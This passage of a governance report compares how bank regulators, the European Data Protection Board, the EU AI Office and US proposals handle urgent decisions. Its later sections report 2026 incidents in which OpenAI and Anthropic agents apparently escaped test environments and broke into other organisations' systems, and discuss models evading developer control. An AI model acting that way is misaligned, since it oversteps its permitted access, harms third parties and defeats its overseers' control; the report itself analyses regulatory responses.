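| Northern Rock public ownership | March 2008 | No | Yes | 161 days from the loan |
| Correcting Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses | None | Yes | No | More than a year, unfinished |
| Systemic risk exception | Monday's opening | Yes | Yes | 2 days from the bank's closure |

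Only a few people made the final decision in each of these cases, so having few decision-makers was not enough to ensure speed. It may still have been necessary in March 2023, since a council as large as the European Systemic Risk Board could have struggled even to assemble its members over the weekend. Legal power was not enough either. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the power to act, but they had neither a deadline nor a danger that everyone could see.

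The failure also tested Britain's new powers under the Banking Act 2009, which let the Bank of England sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary without a normal takeover process. The Bank sold it to HSBC for £1 on the morning of Monday 13 March, the kind of weekend transfer that King had said was impossible for Northern Rock. The subsidiary was an easier case because it was much smaller and not listed on the stock market.

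Quick protection creates what economists call moral hazard. King had warned in September 2007 that easy support would encourage banks to take more risk, and large depositors who expect another exception have less reason to avoid weak banks. To limit the cost to the insurance fund, the law makes other banks pay for losses from using the exception. It also requires the Treasury Secretary to document the decision and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review it for Congress. Supervisors had no similar legal duty to explain each month in which they had not acted.

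### Making supervisors act sooner

Outside reviews support the distinction between slow supervision and the fast rescue. A preliminary GAO report in April 2023 found that regulators had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank but had not taken stronger action soon enough. In September 2023, the Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that the Fed's supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity. These reports make it less likely that the Fed's self-criticism was only meant to justify the tighter rules Barr wanted. But they do not show which of the weekend's conditions mattered most, because there is no similar emergency without the deadline or the legal power to compare it with.

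In 2024 the GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring regulators to act when a bank shows warning signs other than low capital. Existing law requires action when capital falls below certain levels, but Silicon Valley Bank still met its capital requirements shortly before it failed. A trigger based on unresolved findings or very rapid growth would give supervisors something closer to the Monday deadline. Such a trigger could also force action against a sound bank, since rapid growth is not always dangerous.

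Recent reforms have focused more on what supervisors should look for. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to prioritise material financial risks over procedures and paperwork. The OCC and FDIC took a similar approach in their 2026 definition of unsafe banking practices. Supporters can point to the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners criticised many procedures but took until November 2022 to issue a formal finding on interest rate risk. But poor governance was one of the earlier signs of trouble, and examiners who must first show a likely financial loss may have to wait longer to act.

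In November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed its rating system for large bank holding companies so that a company can count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three, provided that the deficiency is not in the most serious category. In 2022, supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank's holding company a deficient rating for governance, which restricted its ability to expand. Under the new system, that rating alone would not have restricted it.

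## The European Data Protection Board and cross-border cases

Unlike Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who had no deadline for acting on their findings, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) must settle a dispute between national privacy regulators within about two and a half months of receiving a complete file. It met that deadline in cases against WhatsApp and Meta, but each case took more than two and a half years in all, most of it before the case reached the Board.

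The Board exists to make data protection authorities consistent in how they apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since May 2018. Its main members are the heads of the 27 member states' authorities. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part without a vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, can vote on disputes only in limited circumstances.

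### One lead authority and many possible objectors

A company active in many EU countries deals mainly with one regulator, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. WhatsApp and Meta have theirs in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their cases. The lead authority investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If none objects, the GDPR treats them as having agreed, and the draft binds them all. In American joint rulemaking, by contrast, a rule fails if one agency does nothing.

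An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", meaning it must explain what is wrong with the draft and what risk the draft poses to people's rights. The lead authority can revise its draft or look for a compromise. If it will not follow an objection and the authorities cannot agree, it must refer the case to the Board (EDPB, 2020).

With so many authorities, at least one is likely to object. In the Meta case, 47 authorities could object, partly because Germany has separate authorities for its states. If each independently had only a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 61%. But an objection is much weaker than a veto. It delays the case by some months, and the objector then has to win a vote.

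### Article 65 step by step

Article 65 of the GDPR lets the Board make binding decisions in three situations: when a lead authority rejects an objection, when authorities disagree about which of them should lead, and when an authority fails to request or follow a required opinion from the Board. The WhatsApp and Meta cases both involved rejected objections. The timetable below is based on EDPB (2021) and the Board's decisions, on the assumption that all 27 national authorities can vote.

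| Step | Time limit | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair and lead authority confirm that the file is complete | None | None |
| Board decides | One month | 18 (two-thirds) |
| Board decides, if the chair extends the deadline for a complex case | One more month | 18 |
| Board decides, if it has still not done so | Two more weeks | 14 (simple majority), or the chair's vote if members are split |
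| Lead authority adopts its final decision | One month from notification | None |

Ten members can block a decision while the two-thirds rule applies, but blocking takes 14 once the threshold drops. A minority of ten to 13 can therefore delay a decision for two months but cannot defeat it, so supporters with 14 votes have little need to make concessions.

The GDPR has no rule that puts the lead authority's draft into effect if the Board misses its last deadline. It relies on the lower voting threshold and the chair's vote to produce a decision, and it bars the authorities concerned from deciding the disputed matter themselves in the meantime.

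The Board did not need the lower threshold in either case. It decided on WhatsApp 44 days after the file was complete and on Meta exactly two months after, the last day on which the two-thirds rule applied. The approaching change to the lower threshold may have helped members agree on Meta, but they may also have just used all the time they had.

### Urgent cases

Article 66 provides a faster route. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months, without waiting for the lead authority. If it thinks final measures are urgent, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Any authority can also ask for one when the competent authority has failed to act despite an urgent need. The Board then has two weeks to decide and needs only a simple majority.

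In the delay model, a simple majority of 27 members takes 0.71T to form. The Board would therefore meet the two-week limit on average only if each member needed less than 20 days to become ready.

Because of this route, a slow lead authority does not quite hold a veto. The main limitation is that the other authority has to show urgency. A company may have broken the law in the same way for years, which makes the violation serious but gives no obvious reason why the Board must act this month.

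If a company has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead authority, and each national authority can act by itself. OpenAI was in this position in early 2023, so Italy's authority could act quickly against ChatGPT. The authorities still had to coordinate afterwards, and Mondaq's *EDPB resolves dispute on Meta transfers and initiates ChatGPT task force* reports that the Board created a task force through which they could cooperate and share information.

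### WhatsApp: a much larger fine

On 10 December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The inquiry covered users and people who had never used the service but whose phone numbers WhatsApp processed. The authority's draft decision proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Allen & Overy's *Irish DPC issues a EUR 225 million fine against WhatsApp*.

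Eight authorities from seven countries objected. Germany's federal authority calculated that the proposed fine came to at most 11 cents per person affected. The Irish authority suggested compromises, and Italy withdrew one objection, but no proposal satisfied everyone.

The EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) required Ireland to change its draft in four main ways:

- find additional violations, including one of the GDPR's general principle of transparency;
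- treat WhatsApp's list of non-users as personal data, even though WhatsApp had converted the phone numbers into codes;
- give WhatsApp three months to comply instead of six;
- raise the fine, taking into account all the violations and the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group.

The Board rejected some of the objections. Italy and Hungary wanted it to treat violations as intentional, but it found no objective evidence that WhatsApp had meant to break the law. It also declined to find that WhatsApp had processed non-users' data unlawfully, because the file did not contain enough evidence. Ireland, the lead authority, had chosen to investigate transparency, and that scope limited what the Board could decide two and a half years later.

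The Board told Ireland to increase the fine but did not set the amount. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021) set it at €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times the original proposal. WhatsApp does not seem to have expected a fine this large. According to Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute* (2021), the company had set aside €77.5 million for possible fines from at least two Irish inquiries.

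### Meta: from no fine to €1.2 billion

The Meta case was about sending Facebook users' data to the United States. On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on such transfers in a case involving the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The next month, the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether Meta could lawfully continue its transfers using standard contracts. In its draft decision of July 2022, the authority found that Meta could not, because American law did not protect the data well enough and Meta had no measures that made up for this. The authority proposed suspending the transfers but not fining Meta.

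No other authority disputed the finding or the suspension. The Austrian, German, Spanish and French authorities wanted a fine as well, and two of them also wanted Meta to deal with data it had already transferred. The Irish authority replied that a fine would be disproportionate and would have little deterrent effect, given how serious a suspension was. It also argued that Meta had acted in good faith while difficult legal questions were unresolved. The objectors answered that a suspension would secure future compliance, whereas a fine would address the past violation.

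The Board agreed with the objectors. It told Ireland to start calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). The maximum for this kind of violation is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, so the calculation had to start at no less than 0.8% of turnover. Ireland also had to order Meta to stop unlawfully processing the transferred data in the United States, including storing it, within six months.

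The final fine of €1.2 billion was the largest yet under the GDPR. The four objectors were fewer than a tenth of the 47 authorities consulted, but that does not mean most of the others opposed a fine. The Board still needed a two-thirds majority when it decided, so at least 18 members must have supported the outcome. Many authorities may have been content to let a few others write the objections.

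### Where the time went

Both Board decisions include detailed chronologies. The one for Meta comes from the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023).

| Stage | WhatsApp (days) | Meta (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irish investigation and draft | 745 | 677 |
| Objections, replies and hearing the company | 161 | 197 |
| At the Board | 55 | 84 |
| Final Irish decision | 23 | 29 |
| Total | 984 | 987 |

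The Board accounts for about 6% of the time in the WhatsApp case and 9% in the Meta case, including the 11 and 25 days it took to complete the files before the legal deadline started to run. The authorities spent more than twice as long exchanging objections and replies as the Board spent settling them. Even if nobody had objected and Ireland had adopted each draft the day it was finished, the decision would still have taken two years for WhatsApp and 22 months for Meta.

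People disagree about what caused such delays. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that critics found the process far too slow, and pointed to Ireland's duty to send its draft findings to other countries. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, blames differences between national procedures and says that investigations have often taken years. The Data Protection Commission (2023) described its Meta investigation as comprehensive and noted that Ireland's High Court had suspended it until 20 May 2021. Meta had sued on 10 September 2020, so its lawsuit can account for at most 252 of the 677 days.

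The chronologies support parts of each explanation. Under Ireland's procedure, one official investigated the WhatsApp case and another decided it. The company commented on the investigator's draft report, the decision-maker's preliminary findings and the proposed penalties before any other authority saw a draft decision. It then commented twice on the other authorities' objections. In the Meta case, the Irish authority also heard from Schrems and the American government. Some of these hearings were unavoidable, because EU law gives a company the right to respond before an authority makes a decision against it, and the Board checks that the company has had the chance.

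Other gaps are harder to attribute to the company or to other authorities. The Irish authority began the decision-making stage on WhatsApp on 4 October 2019 and shared its preliminary findings 230 days later. In the Meta case, the revised draft came 150 days after the company's last comments on the first draft. The chronologies record no other step in either period. The lead authority controlled the timing in both periods, though drafting a complex decision takes time and its officials presumably had other cases.

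Both cases concern companies in the same corporate group and reached the Board because authorities disagreed, so they probably took longer than most cross-border cases. They still show that a strict deadline for a council does little to shorten the total wait if the authority that prepares its cases has no deadline.

### Deadlines for the lead authority

EU lawmakers adopted a regulation on enforcement procedure on 26 November 2025 to speed up the handling of cross-border GDPR complaints (Pingen, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) says it applies from 2 April 2027, and Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement* adds that it will cover only enforcement actions opened after that date.

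An authority will have 15 months to complete an investigation and can take another 12 in particularly complex cases, according to Mondaq's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. A simpler form of cooperation will have a 12-month limit.

An authority will be able to close some complaints without involving other authorities. For example, it could do this if someone complains that a company refused to give them a copy of their data and the company has since provided it. The complainant can object to this early resolution.

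The new limits might not have made much difference to the WhatsApp or Meta inquiries. If the limits had covered the time from the opening of each inquiry to the day Ireland circulated its draft, the two inquiries, at about 24 and 22 months, would have exceeded the 15-month limit but met the extended limit of 27 months. The Irish authority would have had to justify an extension, which is a modest gain in accountability, but it could have worked at the same pace. The reform is more likely to speed up routine complaints. Its effect will also depend on what happens to an authority that misses a deadline, since American agencies missed most of the deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act.

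Another change could improve the evidence that reaches the Board. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes an electronic file that will give authorities more information for their objections to draft decisions. If they can see what the lead authority is collecting during an investigation, they may be able to ask for missing evidence sooner. In the WhatsApp case, the missing evidence became decisive only when the Board could no longer obtain it.

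### Who answers for a Board decision

WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, ruling that the decision was only an intermediate step and did not directly concern the company. WhatsApp could challenge only Ireland's final decision, in a national court.

That would have put the Irish authority in the odd position of defending findings that it had not proposed and could not change. The problem would have been greater in the Meta case, where the authority that imposed the €1.2 billion fine had argued against any fine.

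The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned the order on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. It held that a company can challenge a Board decision directly if, as here, the decision changes the company's legal position and leaves the national authorities no discretion. Settling whether WhatsApp could sue took four and a half years, whereas the Board had made its decision in 55 days. The General Court must now consider whether that decision was right.

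The ruling makes the Board answerable for what it decided, but responsibility for the fine remains divided. The Board determined which violations counted and that the fine had to rise, while the Irish regulator set the amount at €225 million. A company that objects to both the Board's decision and the amount may need to go to two courts. This is fragmented responsibility in Braham and van Hees's sense, though the published record makes it fairly easy to see who was responsible for what. In each decision, the Board names the authorities that objected, sets out their arguments and explains which ones it accepted.

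Delay is harder to challenge in court. The GDPR lets people sue an authority that does not handle their complaint, or that tells them nothing about its progress for three months. But the Irish authority opened the WhatsApp inquiry on its own initiative and dealt separately with complaints from many users and non-users about similar problems. Those people could go to court over their complaints, but not to speed up the inquiry that led to the fine.

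## Who decides under the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by itself, and no national authority can outvote it. For the most capable AI models, EU lawmakers did not use the GDPR's system of a lead authority and a board of national regulators. National authorities oversee most products built with AI, but member states were slow to set up these authorities.

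The Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models on 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, but it had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

### Models and systems

The Act treats models, the underlying technology, differently from systems, the products that use them, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models, which it uses through its AI Office, a part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

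All these providers must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law, supervise most AI systems. Regulators that already oversee a sector keep it. One model can therefore end up under many authorities:

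| Where the model appears | Who supervises |
| --- | --- |
| The model itself | Commission, through the AI Office |
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A feature of a very large social network | AI Office |
| Another company's recruitment software | National market surveillance authority |
| A medical device | National regulator of medical devices |
| A bank's credit scoring | National financial supervisor |
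| A tool used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If companies sold the recruitment software, the device and the credit scoring in all 27 member states, and each state had a separate authority for each product, 83 bodies would supervise products built on this one model. Their powers mostly do not overlap, because each body supervises its own product. But if the fault lies in the model, the national authorities can only ask the Commission to deal with it.

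### Advisers without a veto

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is a multi-body council with one representative from each member state. It advises and coordinates but does not decide cases. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term.

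A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics. The forum adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November, at its second meeting, but this did not delay enforcement because the Commission does not need the forum's agreement.

### What the Omnibus changed

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a package of amendments, took effect six days before the Commission's new powers. It gave the AI Office more control over AI systems but left Articles 88 to 94, on enforcement against model providers, unchanged.

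The AI Office now has sole authority over an AI system when the system's provider, or another company in the provider's group, developed the underlying model. It also has sole authority over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for AI systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions or used in the courts.

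National authorities got some rights in return. If one has good reason to suspect that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the law, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months, saying that it intends to act or explaining why it will not. This act-or-explain duty has no equivalent for models. The Office must also notify the national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system in that country, but it does not need the authority's consent.

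The Omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Office must publish its decisions, apparently including decisions to close a case without finding a violation. The chapter on models has no daily penalties, so the Office can put more pressure on a company over its chatbot than over the model inside it.

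Cases moved to Brussels still require coordination. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The recitals of the Omnibus allow officials enforcing either that law or the AI Act to use information gathered under the other only if the company agrees, so two teams within the Commission may need the consent of the company they are investigating to share information.

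### A dangerous model, step by step

Suppose that a company has been selling a model in the EU for months, and a few members of the scientific panel find that it can take over hospital networks with almost no human help. The case could go through these steps:

| Step | Article | Who else the Commission must involve | Time limit for the authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | Nobody | None |
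| Response to the alert | 90 | Inform the Board before using its powers | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Request for information | 91 | Inform the Board, if the request follows an alert | None |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Consult the Board | None |
| Corrective measures, restriction or recall | 93 | Hear the company, and inform the Board after an alert | None |
| Fine | 101 | Hear the company | None |

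Under a 2025 EU regulation (Springlex, 2025, an unofficial copy), the alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members. With 60 experts, that means 31 votes, however many attend. In the delay model used earlier, 31 of 60 members are ready after 0.72T, or about 22 days if each needs 30 days on average.

Once an alert from the scientific panel is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert is not complete until the information arrives, so the two weeks can start much later. A complete alert does not oblige the Commission to act. Under Article 90, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the Board. The Commission can also start a case without an alert.

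When the Commission requests information from a company, it must set a deadline of its choosing. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, after consulting the Board. No rule requires this consultation to wait for a Board meeting, but if it did wait, a case that reached this stage just after the November meeting would be delayed by more than three months.

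Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measures: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a risk, and limits on sales, up to a full recall. In the text in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restriction and recall mentions no evaluation. The Commission might therefore be able to move straight to a recall in an emergency, although a court would still want to see its evidence. EU product law gives the company at least ten working days to respond first, unless the matter is too urgent.

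The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with €200 million could pay up to €15 million. The company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

The Commission could probably get from the alert to a restriction within a few months if it were determined to, but it could also stay at the information stage for years without missing a deadline. The AI Act removes the vote of the Board, which had a deadline under the GDPR, and leaves the Commission as the only decision-maker. The Commission has almost as much freedom over timing as the Irish authority had as lead authority under the GDPR, where it faced no deadline.

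### The national track starts late

Member states were due to name their authorities by August 2025. The European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that delays in setting up these authorities, along with late technical standards, had jeopardized the rules for high-risk systems. They postponed those rules by 16 months for most systems, to December 2027, and by a year for systems in regulated products, to August 2028. As enforcement began, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* noted that member states still had to ensure their authorities were properly designated and resourced.

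The postponement worked like a default rule in favour of the companies. It applied even in countries whose authorities were ready, so governments that missed their own deadline helped delay firms' obligations across the EU. Until the new dates, the main rules for national authorities to enforce are the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules.

### The first four months of enforcement against models

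The Commission moved quickly at first, sending its first requests for information in August, three or four weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies, which had neither published an adequate summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, had to explain how they complied with the rules on training data and copyright.

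| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August | Enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 24 or 29 August (accounts differ) | First requests for information |
| 9 October | The responsible commissioner meets the scientific panel about the incidents |
| 6 November | Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | Commission receives the companies' replies |
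| Early December | Commission is still assessing the replies |

It is unclear whether the August requests were binding. The Mondaq article calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August ones were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct. For models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, which favours reading the August requests as binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, also found that the AI Office was more demanding than before August.

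The two companies' incidents began before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected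 Europe. Three months after the powers began, the Commission had therefore still not fully noticed the problem, which is the first stage of delay, and a different division of authority would not have changed that.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had imposed no sanction, and the public record shows no qualified alert from the scientific panel and no evaluation under Article 92. The decision delay had passed four months, counted from 2 August, when the Commission could first use its powers. The WhatsApp and Meta cases took two and a half years, but they ended in a decision.

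### Does the Act cover an escaped test?

Real legal doubt may explain part of the delay. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

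Under this reading, a company would learn only after an escape that the Act had covered the test, so the Act would punish the accident without having required any precautions against it. Article 55 may give the Commission a stronger legal basis. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out. This basis is strongest for a model already on sale, because for an unreleased one the Commission would still have to show that the exemption does not apply.

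Only the EU's courts can settle the point, and they are no faster when there is a single enforcer. WhatsApp waited four and a half years to learn whether it could even challenge the European Data Protection Board in court.

### One enforcer or many

Supporters of central enforcement can argue that it is both faster and more accountable. The Commission needs no other authority's consent, and it can hire one team of specialists instead of 27. A national lead authority may also hesitate to act against a company that employs thousands of people in its country. If proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic slip into 2027, the Commission will clearly be responsible, whereas with a council of 27, outsiders would have to find out which members had held back.

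There is little evidence so far that central enforcement is faster. The AI Office sent questions within a month, which shows that it was prepared, but Ireland's regulator also opened its Meta inquiry quickly, and that inquiry took years. Central enforcement has not yet produced a binding decision to compare with the GDPR's record.

Critics worry that politics could influence how the Commission enforces the AI Act, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the American government and seeks its support for global AI rules. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expected formal probes to increase the tension. An independent regulator would feel some of the same pressure, but it would not be conducting the negotiations. If a probe opened in January rather than December, nobody outside the Commission could tell whether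 the reason was diplomacy, legal caution or the time needed to read the replies.

The Commission's exclusive power also means that no other authority can act under the Act if the Commission fails to. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority could act against ChatGPT on its own. Under the AI Act, a national authority that considers a model dangerous can ask the Commission to use its powers, but the Commission has no deadline for answering. National authorities can still enforce other laws that a model violates, such as the GDPR.

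The most practical objection is that the AI Office may lack capacity, and the Omnibus strengthened this objection by giving the office more systems to supervise. Under the new law, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, and the law sets no figure for staff or money. The office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on systems, but this helps only after it has won a case. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as their use of computing power and their test results. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they did so because the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

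A company can challenge a fine in court, and the European Parliament can question the commissioner. But the chapter on models gives no right to a reasoned answer to people who think the Commission has done too little, and more staff would not make the Commission explain a decision to do nothing. National authorities can now demand a reply about a chatbot within four months. Lawmakers would fill some of the gap if they extended that right to the model underneath.

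## American proposals for frontier AI, tested on the incidents of 2026

The European Commission has exclusive power over AI models and has so far used it only to ask questions. The US Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Members of Congress, AI companies and outside groups have proposed more orderly ways to handle such cases. They disagree about who should be able to stop a model and how much danger would justify it.

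### The June suspension

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June. The order asked developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government then went beyond voluntary measures. Anthropic says that export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June, that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and that access returned the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

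Export controls restrict which technologies companies may supply to foreign countries and people. They gave the government a power it could use immediately, much as the systemic risk exception did during the bank failures of March 2023. But Congress did not write them as a way to judge whether an AI model is safe.

The main criticism concerns secrecy. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot tell what to fix, and Congress cannot check whether officials apply them equally to every company.

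Some of this secrecy may protect national security. Detailed criteria could reveal to hostile states which capabilities worry the government most, and the evidence behind a suspension might show others how to misuse the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect any body that tests frontier models to produce such sensitive findings quickly. They recommend publishing ratings, giving the company confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. Officials could explain a suspension in the same way, by publishing the type of risk and the conditions for lifting the order but withholding the evidence.

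CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. That made an explanation especially important, because without published reasons outsiders could not easily tell a security measure from retaliation.

### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its charter names three vice-chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also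 members.

In Brei and Gadanecz's classification, the force is a multi-body council with soft powers. Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, gives it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". Neither the announcement nor the reported charter gives it power over companies, so Ferguson would have to use the Federal Trade Commission's powers to act against an AI developer. The president could still order agencies to follow the force's advice, so the force may have more influence than its formal position suggests.

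The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The force will also examine how companies report breaches and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will consider whether the law should require companies to report such incidents.

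Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Clayton expects methods of governing AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both agencies have binding powers under laws that Congress passed.

The force's findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. By contrast, the chair of the FSOC must by law testify to Congress every year.

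### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

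A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available;
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
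- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer can normally respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

| Days after the developer receives the order | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
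| 40 | Latest decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days after the Secretary issues it. At the hearing, held within the Commerce Department, the Secretary must show that enough evidence supports the order. To renew a final order, the Secretary needs a new finding based on current facts.

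Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must rule on that request before issuing a final order. If there is no ruling by day 45, the restriction ends, and the Secretary cannot impose a second provisional order without materially different facts. This rule protects a company from an indefinite suspension, but it could also lift the restriction on a dangerous model because officials missed a deadline.

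The bill requires the Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but explicitly does not require the Under Secretary's agreement. As a result, nobody in the executive branch except the president could easily stop the Secretary from acting.

Courts cannot review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order has replaced it. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or capricious, the standard under which MetLife won its case against the FSOC.

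The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act it could have begun and ended before any court could ordinarily review it. Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order, and Congress a copy. The public might have learned of the order officially only when the Secretary lifted it, because the bill requires publication of final orders and rescissions but not of provisional orders.

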